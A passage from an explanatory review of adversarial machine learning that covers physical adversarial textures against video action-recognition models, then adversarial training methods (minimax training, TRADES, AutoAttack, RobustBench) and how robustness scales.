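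ln(1 + exp( (s(aᵢ, cᵢ) − s(aᵢ, aⱼ)) / 0.1 ))

If an attacked video has a similarity of 0.9 to its clean version and 0.3 to another attacked video, the loss is about 6. Swapping the two similarities gives a loss of about 0.002. Minimising the loss therefore moves all attacked videos towards one region of the model's representation, away from their clean versions. A refinement stage then lowers the probability of the correct answer, giving more weight to videos that show little of the texture.

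In simulation, Xia and colleagues drew the texture onto 605 clips of people working in kitchens and 328 clips of people handling objects, and held back about 40% for testing. They counted an attack as successful if it made a correct prediction wrong. TARA's average success rate across three models was 41.1% on the held-out kitchen clips, compared with 35.7% for EOT with the same trajectories and 4.4% for a plain black texture. On the held-out object-handling clips, the averages were 26.0%, 20.2% and 6.4%.

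Most of the effect came from the trajectories. When the researchers optimised the texture at a fixed position in the centre of the image, its success rate on the kitchen clips fell to 6.6%, barely above the black texture's rate. Removing the alignment stage lowered it only to 36.4%.

They also varied the video and the trajectory separately for one model, V-JEPA2-L, a version of Meta's V-JEPA 2. These tests were still simulated and used 74 clips in each condition.

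| Video | Trajectory | EOT | TARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Seen | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| Seen in training | New | 24.3% | 31.5% |
| New | Seen | 32.4% | 43.2% |
| New | New | 16.2% | 28.8% |

New videos alone didn't weaken TARA, but its performance fell by 9 to 14 percentage points with new movement trajectories.

### What the printed results imply

For the physical test, Xia and colleagues printed the TARA and EOT textures, attached them to objects and filmed people performing actions. They compared these recordings with matching ones that had a white patch in the same spot. A separate group of people confirmed that the actions were still recognisable. The researchers tested the prints only on V-JEPA2-L, with full knowledge of the model. They also drew the textures digitally onto their real-world recordings, using the measured trajectories.

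| Task | Texture | Drawn digitally | Printed and filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipating the next action | EOT | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Anticipating the next action | TARA | 32.4% | 32.1% |
| Recognising the action | EOT | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Recognising the action | TARA | 25.8% | 28.2% |

Printing the textures barely lowered their success rates, whereas moving from simulated rooms to a real office weakened the attacks in the speech experiments of Ettenhofer and colleagues. The rates are modest because the simulated attack was already modest on this model. Another version, V-JEPA2.1-B, was much more vulnerable. Both textures caused errors on 58.8% of its correct predictions when drawn digitally onto the real-world recordings. Nobody printed a texture for that model, so 32.1% shouldn't be taken as the upper limit for printed textures.

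When printed, TARA beat EOT by 3.5 points for anticipation and 5.1 for recognition, which is weak evidence that it is the better physical attack. Xia and colleagues don't state how many printed clips they tested. The smallest samples that fit the percentages are 28 clips for anticipation and 39 for recognition, which would make TARA's lead one clip and two clips. Even with three times as many clips, differences of this size could easily be chance. The simulated tests are better evidence of TARA's advantage, though its lead on held-out kitchen clips for V-JEPA2-L was only one point.

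Some of the errors may also have nothing to do with the texture. People never perform an action exactly the same way twice, so the model might label two white-patch recordings of the same action differently. A second white-patch recording of each action would show how often this happens.

About seven in ten correct predictions stayed correct with the printed texture present, and the attack wasn't designed to cause any particular error. An attacker who needs the system to miss one action at one moment would usually fail. A robot that relies on such predictions all day is more vulnerable, because an attacker can leave the texture in place and wait for an error. Strong blur weakened TARA in simulation, so fast movement or poor focus may lower its success rate further.

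### Where the physical evidence is thin

Physical attacks on still-image models have a much larger literature than those on video models. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) is entirely about face recognition and covers work from 2016 onwards. Li and colleagues' survey of robots and vehicles lists 14 physical attacks on vision, several of which were tested only in simulators. Twelve of the attacks target classifiers or detectors and two target trackers, but none targets a model that classifies whole clips.

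*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) states that real-world tests of patches are usually limited and qualitative. One exception is *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), which measured how 24-centimetre printed patches performed at different distances and angles and found them most effective at 1 to 1.5 metres.

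Speech lies somewhere in between. Several teams have played attacks in real rooms and counted how often the transcript matched the target exactly. Their results disagree, which at least shows how much they depend on the room. For models that classify whole clips, the physical evidence discussed here comes from an attack with one light bulb, reported without a success rate, the patches of Du and colleagues, and the TARA prints. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) still listed physical attacks on video as a topic for future research.

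Transfer between models is one of the largest gaps. Neither Pony and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues tested their physical attack on a model other than the one they had optimised it for, although few real attackers would have access to that model's internals. Another gap is how long an attack lasts. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) calls for attack papers to report persistence over time, but the TARA rates count predictions on short clips, so they don't show whether a model shown the same object for a minute would stay wrong or soon recover.

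## Expected loss and worst-case loss as training objectives

Every attack described so far starts from a finished model. The defender can respond earlier, by choosing what training should minimise. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set out the main candidates side by side. The simplest is expected-loss minimisation, which is ordinary training:

minimise 𝔼[ L(f(x), y) ] over θ

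Here 𝔼 is the average over the training examples. Minimizing the average loss makes a model accurate on inputs like those in its training data, but the objective does not account for small changes to an input.

Data augmentation adds a random perturbation to each example, from a distribution that the defender chooses:

minimise 𝔼[ average over random δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ] over θ

Training on expected loss is the defender's counterpart of expectation over transformation (EOT). It lowers the error under random changes, provided they occur about as often as the defender assumed.

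Minimax training replaces the inner average with a maximum:

minimise 𝔼[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ] over θ

The defender chooses θ first, and the attacker, knowing θ, then chooses the worst δ for each example. If L is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the objective equals the share of examples on which at least one permitted perturbation causes an error. A low value therefore limits the harm from every perturbation in S, however the attacker finds it. But the objective is an average over examples, so a model can do well on it and fail completely on a few images.

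A maximum is never smaller than an average, so the worst-case loss is at least as high as the average loss under random perturbations. The table gives the accuracy that Robey and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8. They used PGD to approximate the maximum in both training and testing.

| Training | Clean images | Random noise | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% |
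| Random noise | 94.21% | 91.15% | 1.08% |
| Minimax | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% |

Augmentation did not improve accuracy here, even against the kind of noise used in training. Minimax training greatly improved accuracy under attack but lowered it by ten percentage points on clean images.

### A sticker in one of 100 positions

Suppose a sticker can go in any of 100 positions on an image, and a defender must choose between two models. Model A errs on every image at exactly one position, which varies from image to image. Model B errs on 5% of images wherever the sticker goes, and never on the others.

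| Model | Error at a random position | Error at the worst position |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 100% |
| B | 5% | 5% |

A defender who minimises the average loss over positions, as in augmentation, would choose A, while one who minimises the worst-case loss would choose B. If the stickers are specks of dirt that land at random, A is clearly better. But an attacker who can compute the bad position from the gradient will defeat A every time. Even an attacker who can only test ten random positions on a copy of the model will find the bad one for 10% of images, twice B's error rate.

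Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, ran a similar comparison with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's size. To find the worst case, they tried 775 combinations on each image. That was too slow for training, so their version of minimax training drew ten random combinations and used the one with the highest loss. These are the accuracies on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

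| Training | Unaltered | Random change | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| Random changes | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| Worst of ten | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

Augmentation helped against random changes but hardly at all in the worst case. Training on the worst of ten random changes helped far more in the worst case and also beat augmentation on random changes. Harder training examples can therefore improve both measures, so a real defender doesn't have to choose between them, even though the sticker example might suggest a trade-off. They also slow training, which took about six times as long here.

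On CIFAR-10, augmentation alone raised worst-case accuracy from 2.80% to 58.90%, and worst-of-ten training raised it to 69.17%. Random draws can be a fair substitute for the worst case when the attacker controls only three numbers (an angle and two shifts), but a much poorer one when the attacker controls thousands of pixels.

### The margin of a linear classifier

The linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples also shows how much the effects of random and worst-case changes can differ. The label y is +1 or −1, and the score is w·x + b, where w holds the weights. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the classifier is right.

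A perturbation changes the margin by the sum of y·wᵢ·δᵢ over all inputs. If each δᵢ lies between −ε and ε, no term can be lower than −ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches that minimum in every term at once by choosing δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ). The lowest possible margin is therefore:

y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This is the exact worst case, so nobody needs PGD to find it.

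Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each δᵢ is +ε or −ε. The average change in the margin is zero. Each term has variance ε²wᵢ², and the variances of independent terms add, so the standard deviation of the change is ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With n equal weights of size a, ‖w‖₁ is n·a and ‖w‖₂ is √n·a, so the worst case is √n times the standard deviation, or 100 times for 10,000 weights.

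For example, suppose each of the 10,000 weights is 0.01, ε is 0.03 and the margin on some image is 2. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), the two-class form of cross-entropy.

| Perturbation | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.127 |
| Random signs | 2, give or take 0.03 | 0.127 |
| Worst case | −1 | 1.313 |

Noise with random signs would cause an error only if it moved the margin by about 67 standard deviations. The average loss under this noise equals the clean loss to three decimal places, so augmenting the training data with it would have almost no effect on the classifier's weights.

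Goodfellow and colleagues derived the worst-case formula and tested the same idea on a neural network for handwritten digits. With ordinary training, the network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with a random +ε or −ε on each pixel lowered the error only to 86.2%, while training on FGSM examples lowered it to 17.9%. They also point out that the term ε‖w‖₁ is inside the loss, while the usual penalty on large weights is added to it. If the margin is 10 in the example above, the worst-case margin is 7 and the loss is 0.001, so the term does little to shrink the weights further.

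The ratio of 100 depends on the weights being equal. If only one weight is nonzero, the ratio is 1, and random signs cause the worst possible change half the time. Minimax training thus favours a classifier that relies on a few strong inputs over one that adds up many weak ones.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved a version that holds for any weights, by measuring the perturbation's overall length (its l2 norm) instead of its largest entry. To change a linear classifier's answer in d dimensions, noise in a random direction must typically be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation. The paper extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are not too curved.

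They also considered an attacker who can search for the worst direction only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The factor then falls to about √(d/m), so an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the shortest one. The pixels under a sticker aren't a random subspace, but the result is consistent with the success of attacks that make large changes to a small part of an image.

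### Committing before capture

Minimax training usually computes a new perturbation for each training image, whereas a physical attacker must choose one before the image is captured. The training adversary is therefore at least as strong as the physical attacker if both choose from the same permitted set of perturbations.

Let ℓ(δ, t) be the loss when the attacker uses perturbation δ and the camera captures the scene under conditions t. The claim is:

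max over δ of 𝔼ₜ[ ℓ(δ, t) ] ≤ 𝔼ₜ[ max over δ of ℓ(δ, t) ]

The left side is the best result for an attacker who chooses one δ before capture, which is what EOT looks for. The right side is the result for an attacker who chooses δ after seeing each capture.

1. Pick any permitted perturbation δ₀. Under any conditions t, ℓ(δ₀, t) is at most max over δ of ℓ(δ, t), because δ₀ is one of the options in that maximum.
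2. Average both sides over t. The inequality still holds, so 𝔼ₜ[ ℓ(δ₀, t) ] is at most 𝔼ₜ[ max over δ of ℓ(δ, t) ].
3. The right side doesn't depend on δ₀. The inequality therefore holds for every permitted δ₀, including the one that makes the left side largest.

In the two-pixel model used earlier to explain EOT, the attacker wanted a low score, and the best single pattern chosen before capture averaged −1. An attacker who knew in advance whether each capture would keep or swap the pixels could get −3 every time by printing (−1, +1) when they are kept and (+1, −1) when they are swapped.

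The same proof works if we average over images instead of captures, so a single patch that must work in any scene can do no better on average than patches designed for each scene. The digital flicker attacks of Pony and colleagues are consistent with this, because their universal pattern needed a much larger offset than the patterns made for individual videos.

Minimax training only protects a model against changes in the permitted set. A model trained against changes of up to eight brightness levels per pixel has no guarantee against a sticker that changes some pixels by 200. On CIFAR-10, a network that Engstrom and colleagues trained against small pixel changes classified only 6.02% of images correctly under the worst rotation and shift, compared with 2.80% for an ordinary network. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak performance of such training against stickers and printed glasses to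 the same kind of mismatch between the changes used in training and those used in the attack.

The inequality also refers to the true maximum, which neural network training can only approximate. If PGD misses the worst perturbation for each capture, a well-optimised sticker may do more damage than the perturbations simulated in training.

Even with an exact maximum, the adaptive attacker's success rate can overstate a model's vulnerability to a committed attacker. If every score in the two-pixel model is raised by 1.5, an adaptive attacker still causes an error in every capture, with a score of −1.5. But no single printed pattern can cause an error in both kinds of capture, so a committed attacker succeeds at most half the time.

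### Rare perturbations and rare attackers

Robey and colleagues object that minimax training sacrifices a lot of performance to guard against a few rare perturbations. They propose counting an example as an error only if more than a fraction ρ of random perturbations make the model wrong. In the sticker example, exactly one position in 100 fools Model A, so it has no errors when ρ is 1% but fails on every image when ρ is 0.5%.

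They proved, for two classes with normally distributed inputs, that the extra error from this requirement shrinks roughly as 1/√d in high dimensions for any ρ above zero. As with the linear classifier above, this is because almost all random perturbations leave the margin nearly unchanged. If ρ is exactly zero, the extra error doesn't vanish.

On CIFAR-10, their method kept clean accuracy at 93.82% and classified 88.55% of images correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations, compared with 82.32% for minimax training. But its accuracy under PGD was 0.71%. The share of bad perturbations in S measures how often a random perturbation will cause an error, but an attacker with a gradient doesn't choose perturbations at random. The objection is sound for a model that only has to cope with noise and dirt.

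Perturbations that cause errors are also not always rare. Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random rotations and shifts on each image and kept the worst one, which cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.62% to 20.13%.

However, attackers may be rare. Suppose an attacker puts a share q of all stickers in the worst position and the rest land at random. Model A then errs on (1 − q) × 1% + q × 100% of images, and Model B on 5%. A therefore makes fewer errors overall when q is below about 4%. But attackers choose which errors to cause, so those errors may do more harm. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an accidental one, B becomes the better choice once q exceeds about 0.4%. Attacks are probably rarer than that for an app that sorts holiday photographs, but may well be more common for a face recogniser that unlocks a door.

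### The cost in accuracy

Minimax training lowered clean accuracy by ten points in the first table. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no training method can achieve robustness without lowering clean accuracy.

In their task, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of d weak features is the label times a small number η, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, one weak feature predicts the label only slightly better than a coin toss. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

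An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves that average from +0.03 to −0.03 when the label is +1, and does the reverse when it is −1. The average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean error rate of e has an accuracy of at most 19e under this attack. The limit is 19% for a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data, and 76% for one that is 96% accurate.

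The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the features disagree, such as those where the strong feature is +1 but the weak features point to −1. On clean data, these inputs come from the 5% of negative examples whose strong feature is wrong. Under attack, they come from the 95% of positive examples whose strong feature is right, so they are 19 times as common. The two kinds of input have the same distribution, so even with more training data a classifier can't tell them apart, and the answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

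The same task also shows a benefit of minimax training. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, when the weak features are slightly stronger, a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) trained to minimise the expected loss is more than 99% accurate on clean data but less than 1% accurate under attack. Training it to minimise the worst-case loss instead makes it 95% accurate in both cases.

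Whether the task resembles real recognition is disputed. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition. The objection has some merit, because the attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class, so someone who knew only the statistics would conclude that the label had changed. The theorem is relevant to images if people judge them by something like the strong feature and don't notice the weak ones.

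*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. In standard test sets, images from different classes are far enough apart that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. If so, the lost accuracy comes from current training methods. But knowing that such a classifier exists is not enough to train one. Tsipras and colleagues had already suggested that, even where a perfect classifier exists, networks may get part of their accuracy from weak features, in which case minimax training would still lower their accuracy.

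The effect of minimax training on clean accuracy also depends on the permitted set and the amount of data. In the ImageNet experiment above, training on the worst of ten rotations and shifts did not reduce clean accuracy. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) claims gains in both accuracy and robustness in its title. Tsipras and colleagues found that minimax training improved clean accuracy when training examples were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits, but reduced it as the dataset grew.

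### The cost in data

A robust classifier may also need many more examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes whose examples scatter around opposite points, μ and −μ, in d dimensions. They set the scatter so that one training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√d. They proved that no learning algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

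The worst-case margin helps to explain why. Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of μ is 1, and each entry of an example has added noise with a standard deviation of 6. A classifier that uses one positive example as its weights is right on about 99.7% of new examples. The noise in the weights mostly cancels out in the score, but it doesn't cancel in ‖w‖₁, which is about 48,500, compared with 10,000 for μ. With ε = 0.25, an attacker can lower the margin by ε‖w‖₁, or about 12,100. A typical margin is 10,000, so accuracy falls to about 28%. If the weights are the average of 25 examples, ‖w‖₁ is about 12,700 and the attacker can lower the margin by about 3,200, so the classifier still gets almost every example right.

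Schmidt and colleagues needed only one fixed perturbation per class to prove their lower bound on the amount of training data. The extra data is therefore necessary even against an attacker who chooses the perturbation before the input is captured.

The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10. A network trained against PGD could fit the training images even under attack, but its accuracy under attack was only 47% on test images, about 50 points lower than on the training images. On clean test images it was about 87% accurate. The 47% was the best published result at the time, but the best model tested in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) reached about 71% under a stronger set of attacks.

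The number of extra training examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. Pixels in images of handwritten digits are mostly close to black or white, so rounding each one to the nearer extreme removes most small changes. Schmidt and colleagues proved that for purely binary data, this kind of rounding reduces the number of examples needed for robust accuracy to the number needed for clean accuracy. Photographs and speech can't be rounded so drastically without losing much of their content.

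### Cross-entropy as a substitute for errors

Minimax training is usually described as a zero-sum game, in which the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Both sides care about errors, but an error count has no useful gradient, so training uses cross-entropy instead. Robey and colleagues (2023) argue that this substitution is safe for the defender but not for the attacker.

Up to a constant factor, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error. When the defender lowers an upper bound, the error has to stay below it. When the attacker raises the bound, the error need not rise at all. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations, which give these probabilities:

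| Perturbation | Correct class | Strongest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | Right |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can choose a perturbation that the model still classifies correctly, even when another perturbation would cause an error. The defender then trains on the harmless perturbation instead of the harmful one.

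Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score. This difference is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the image. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the resulting images, so the two sides have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum. The attacker has to run a separate search for each wrong class (nine on CIFAR-10) and keep the result with the largest difference. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same case for separate objectives.

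The measured effect is smaller than one might expect from the argument. A CIFAR-10 network with ordinary minimax training had a robust accuracy of 45.91% under 40 steps of PGD and 43.64% under ten steps of the new attack, so PGD overestimated its robustness by about two points. Training with the new attack raised accuracy under the new attack to 44.54%.

The new method made more difference late in training. Between its best point and the end of training, the ordinary network's robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 46.74% to 39.90%, while that of the network trained with the new method fell only from 45.67% to 45.39%. A defender can avoid most of the ordinary network's drop by stopping training at the right moment. These tests used only ten classes, though, and in the example above the attacker would favor the harmless perturbation even more strongly as the number of classes grew.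 With 1,000 classes, its cross-entropy could be almost 7, while that of the harmful one would still be 0.71.

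## How adversarial training works against small pixel changes

Nobody can compute the exact maximum in the minimax objective for a large neural network, so adversarial training uses the best perturbation that PGD finds. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network this way with ε = 8. Each update has five steps:

1. The program draws a batch of training images with their labels.
2. It shifts each image to a random starting point within eight brightness levels of the original.
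3. Keeping the parameters θ fixed, it takes seven PGD steps of two levels each, which raise the loss on each image separately.
4. It computes the average loss on the attacked images, using their original labels, and the gradient of that loss with respect to θ.
5. It moves θ slightly against the gradient, as in ordinary training, and draws the next batch.

Each update changes the parameters θ, so the old perturbations are out of date. The program attacks an image from a new random point each time the image comes up, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in trying several starting points per update.

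The attack in step 3 has to be strong. A network trained with FGSM instead classified 95.1% of FGSM examples correctly, more than its 90.3% on clean images, but 0.0% of PGD examples. FGSM produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network could overfit to them. The network also has to be large enough. On handwritten digits, very small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, although networks of the same size were accurate after ordinary training.

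PGD training raised the larger CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the twenty-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8% and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

### Danskin's theorem

Step 4 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on θ. Danskin's theorem explains when this is legitimate. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss on one image:

φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y)

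If the loss has a continuous gradient with respect to θ and only one perturbation, δ*, attains the maximum, the gradient of φ equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*. A small enough change in θ keeps the maximizing perturbation close to δ*, so the program can compute this gradient with δ* held fixed.

Suppose a model has one parameter and the attacker has two perturbations, which give losses of θ² and (θ − 4)². At θ = 3 the losses are 9 and 1, so the first perturbation is worse. The slope of its loss is 6, so the defender lowers θ. Moving to 2.9 reduces the worst-case loss to 8.41. But if a weak attack finds only the second perturbation, whose loss has a slope of −2, the defender raises θ. At 3.1 the worst-case loss is 9.61, so the model is less robust than before.

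Many neural networks violate the theorem's conditions because they have kinks where the gradient jumps, but Mądry and colleagues reasonably argue that training almost never lands exactly on one. A more serious violation is that PGD finds local maxima that may not be the highest. They reply that the theorem still applies to the part of S in which the local maximum is the highest point. This is a much weaker claim, since an update that helps in one part of S can do harm in another, as in the example.

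When several perturbations tie for the maximum, the gradient at one of them doesn't always show how to lower the worst-case loss, although they also claim that it does. At θ = 2 both losses in the example are 4, and any change to θ that lowers one raises the other. Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties probably aren't, because PGD runs from different starting points ended at distinct perturbations with very similar losses. The best support for the algorithm is therefore experimental. The loss on attacked images fell steadily during training, and the finished networks resisted attacks they had not trained on.

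### A common test

A weak attack makes any model look robust, so researchers needed a standard attack to compare training methods. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy is an untargeted version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
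- Targeted Auto-PGD uses the difference between class scores, divided by their spread, so a network can't weaken the attack by scaling up all its scores.
- FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradient, so it can catch a model that merely hides its gradient from attackers.

AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended models. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), many were over ten percentage points less robust than originally reported.

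RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In a version from late 2020, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 94.78% on clean images and 0.00% under attack with ε = 8. Four published defences scored below 2% under attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, less than two points below the figure they had reported. RobustBench still used AutoAttack as its standard tool in 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

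### Making training cheaper

Each PGD step needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. A ten-step attack therefore adds ten of each to the one of each that a training update already needs. Total compute rises by somewhat less than a factor of eleven, because attack steps need gradients for the pixels but not for the parameters. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the factor at nine.

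On large datasets, researchers often use fewer attack steps. *Generalist++* (2025) used three steps instead of ten on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) treats 50 passes through the data with two attack steps as requiring roughly the same compute as 75 passes with one step or 37.5 with three. In each case, passes × (steps + 1) = 150.

Free adversarial training adds almost no computation for the attack. Backpropagation can compute the slopes for parameters and pixels in the same backward pass, so the program updates θ and δ together. It repeats this on each batch, perhaps eight times, keeping δ from one repetition to the next. With eight repetitions, going through the dataset one eighth as often keeps the total number of passes about the same as in ordinary training. The drawback is that δ takes only one step for each version of θ, so the attack is always based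 on earlier versions of the network.

Another option is to train with a single attack step from a random starting point. *Fast is better than free* (2020) trained a fairly small network this way, and it scored 43.21% on RobustBench, almost as high as the much larger network of Mądry and colleagues. But single-step training can fail suddenly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared one-step and ten-step training on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, at four perturbation sizes. At the three smaller sizes, the one-step method was at most 1.1 points less accurate under AutoAttack. At the largest size, its accuracy was 0.00%, compared with 4.13% for ten steps. This resembles the failure that Mądry and colleagues saw with FGSM.

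### TRADES

Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images, which gave the defender no direct way to choose how much clean accuracy to give up. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, a method that splits the error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of clean images that the model gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that the model gets right but that a permitted perturbation can push across a nearby decision boundary. If a model classifies 85% of clean images correctly and 55% under the worst attack, its natural error is 15% and its boundary error is 30%.

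TRADES has a term for each part:

minimise 𝔼[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) ] over θ

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the output under attack, and a larger β gives it more weight.

TRADES won the final round of a 2018 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. In the 2020 version of RobustBench it scored 53.08%, nine points more than the network of Mądry and colleagues. The two networks had the same architecture, but the TRADES network's clean accuracy was about two points lower. Later work cited in *Auto-ART* found that TRADES can hide gradients at some settings, so testing with PGD alone may overstate its robustness.

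### Early stopping and more data

Extra passes through the data usually do little harm to test accuracy in ordinary training, but in adversarial training they can cause robust overfitting, the late fall in robust accuracy that Robey and colleagues measured. In a CIFAR-10 experiment from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, the fall began soon after the 100th pass, when the program first reduced the size of its updates. The network kept improving on attacked training images, but what it learned no longer helped on new ones.

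Early stopping is a simple remedy. The defender attacks a separate set of images after each pass and keeps the version of the network that does best on them. On RobustBench, the model from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), which combined PGD training with early stopping, scored 53.42%, slightly higher than TRADES but with a network twice as wide. Some of TRADES's apparent advantage over the original method may therefore come from when training stopped.

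More data addresses the cause of overfitting, as the theory of Schmidt and colleagues would suggest. The second term of TRADES doesn't use the correct label, so it can also use unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version in which an ordinary classifier first guesses the labels of extra images, and the robust network then trains on the original and extra images. Two RobustBench entries from October 2020 suggest how much extra data can help. Both used the same large architecture, but the one with extra data scored 65.87% and the other 57.14%.

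Researchers later replaced collected images with generated ones. Bartoldson and colleagues used diffusion models and similar generators to make hundreds of millions of CIFAR-10-like images. They beat the previous record by training on one real image for every seven generated ones. A network they trained only on generated images also narrowly beat that record, with 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

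### The best results so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The table combines its figures with those in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), by the research group UCSC-VLAA. The last column gives the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model in *VanillaBench*.

| Dataset and bound | Robust model | Clean | AutoAttack | Best ordinary model |
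|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | UCSC-VLAA's ViT-g | 83.9% | 71.0% | 91.0% |

The first two models led their RobustBench rankings when Bunzel published the comparison in July 2026, but the newest entry on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The third scores higher than any ImageNet model Bunzel counted. Even the best CIFAR-10 model, which has only ten classes to choose from, gets almost a quarter of the images wrong when each pixel value may change by 3% of the brightness range.

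The last column makes adversarial training look more harmful to accuracy than it is, because the best ordinary models also have better architectures and often more data. Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found that the robust models were 8.5 points less accurate on clean images on average. For CIFAR-10 models with an exact match, the average gap was 7.9 points.

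*MeanSparse* (2024) modifies a network after adversarial training. For each internal feature, it measures the average value over the training set and replaces any value close to that average with the average. Small variations around the average, including many that an attacker causes, then do not affect later layers.

UCSC-VLAA relied on scale instead. The group's largest model first processed 5.12 billion training samples at 84 by 84 pixels, then far fewer at higher resolutions. The computation stayed manageable because an 84 by 84 image has about one seventh as many pixels as the usual 224 by 224, and the attack took only two or three steps. The model beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points.

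### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how much more scaling could improve robustness on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted curves that relate the loss under attack to network size, the amount of data and image quality. The curves showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, scored one point higher. Their best network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

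The curves also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors current in 2024. This forecast extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used about 10²² operations in total, and it assumes training methods stay the same.

To find out why accuracy might level off, three members of the research team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had misclassified. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Using these three people's answers and GPT-4's, the researchers judged 727 images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made the image look like something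 else. Removing these images raised the network's accuracy to 79.49%.

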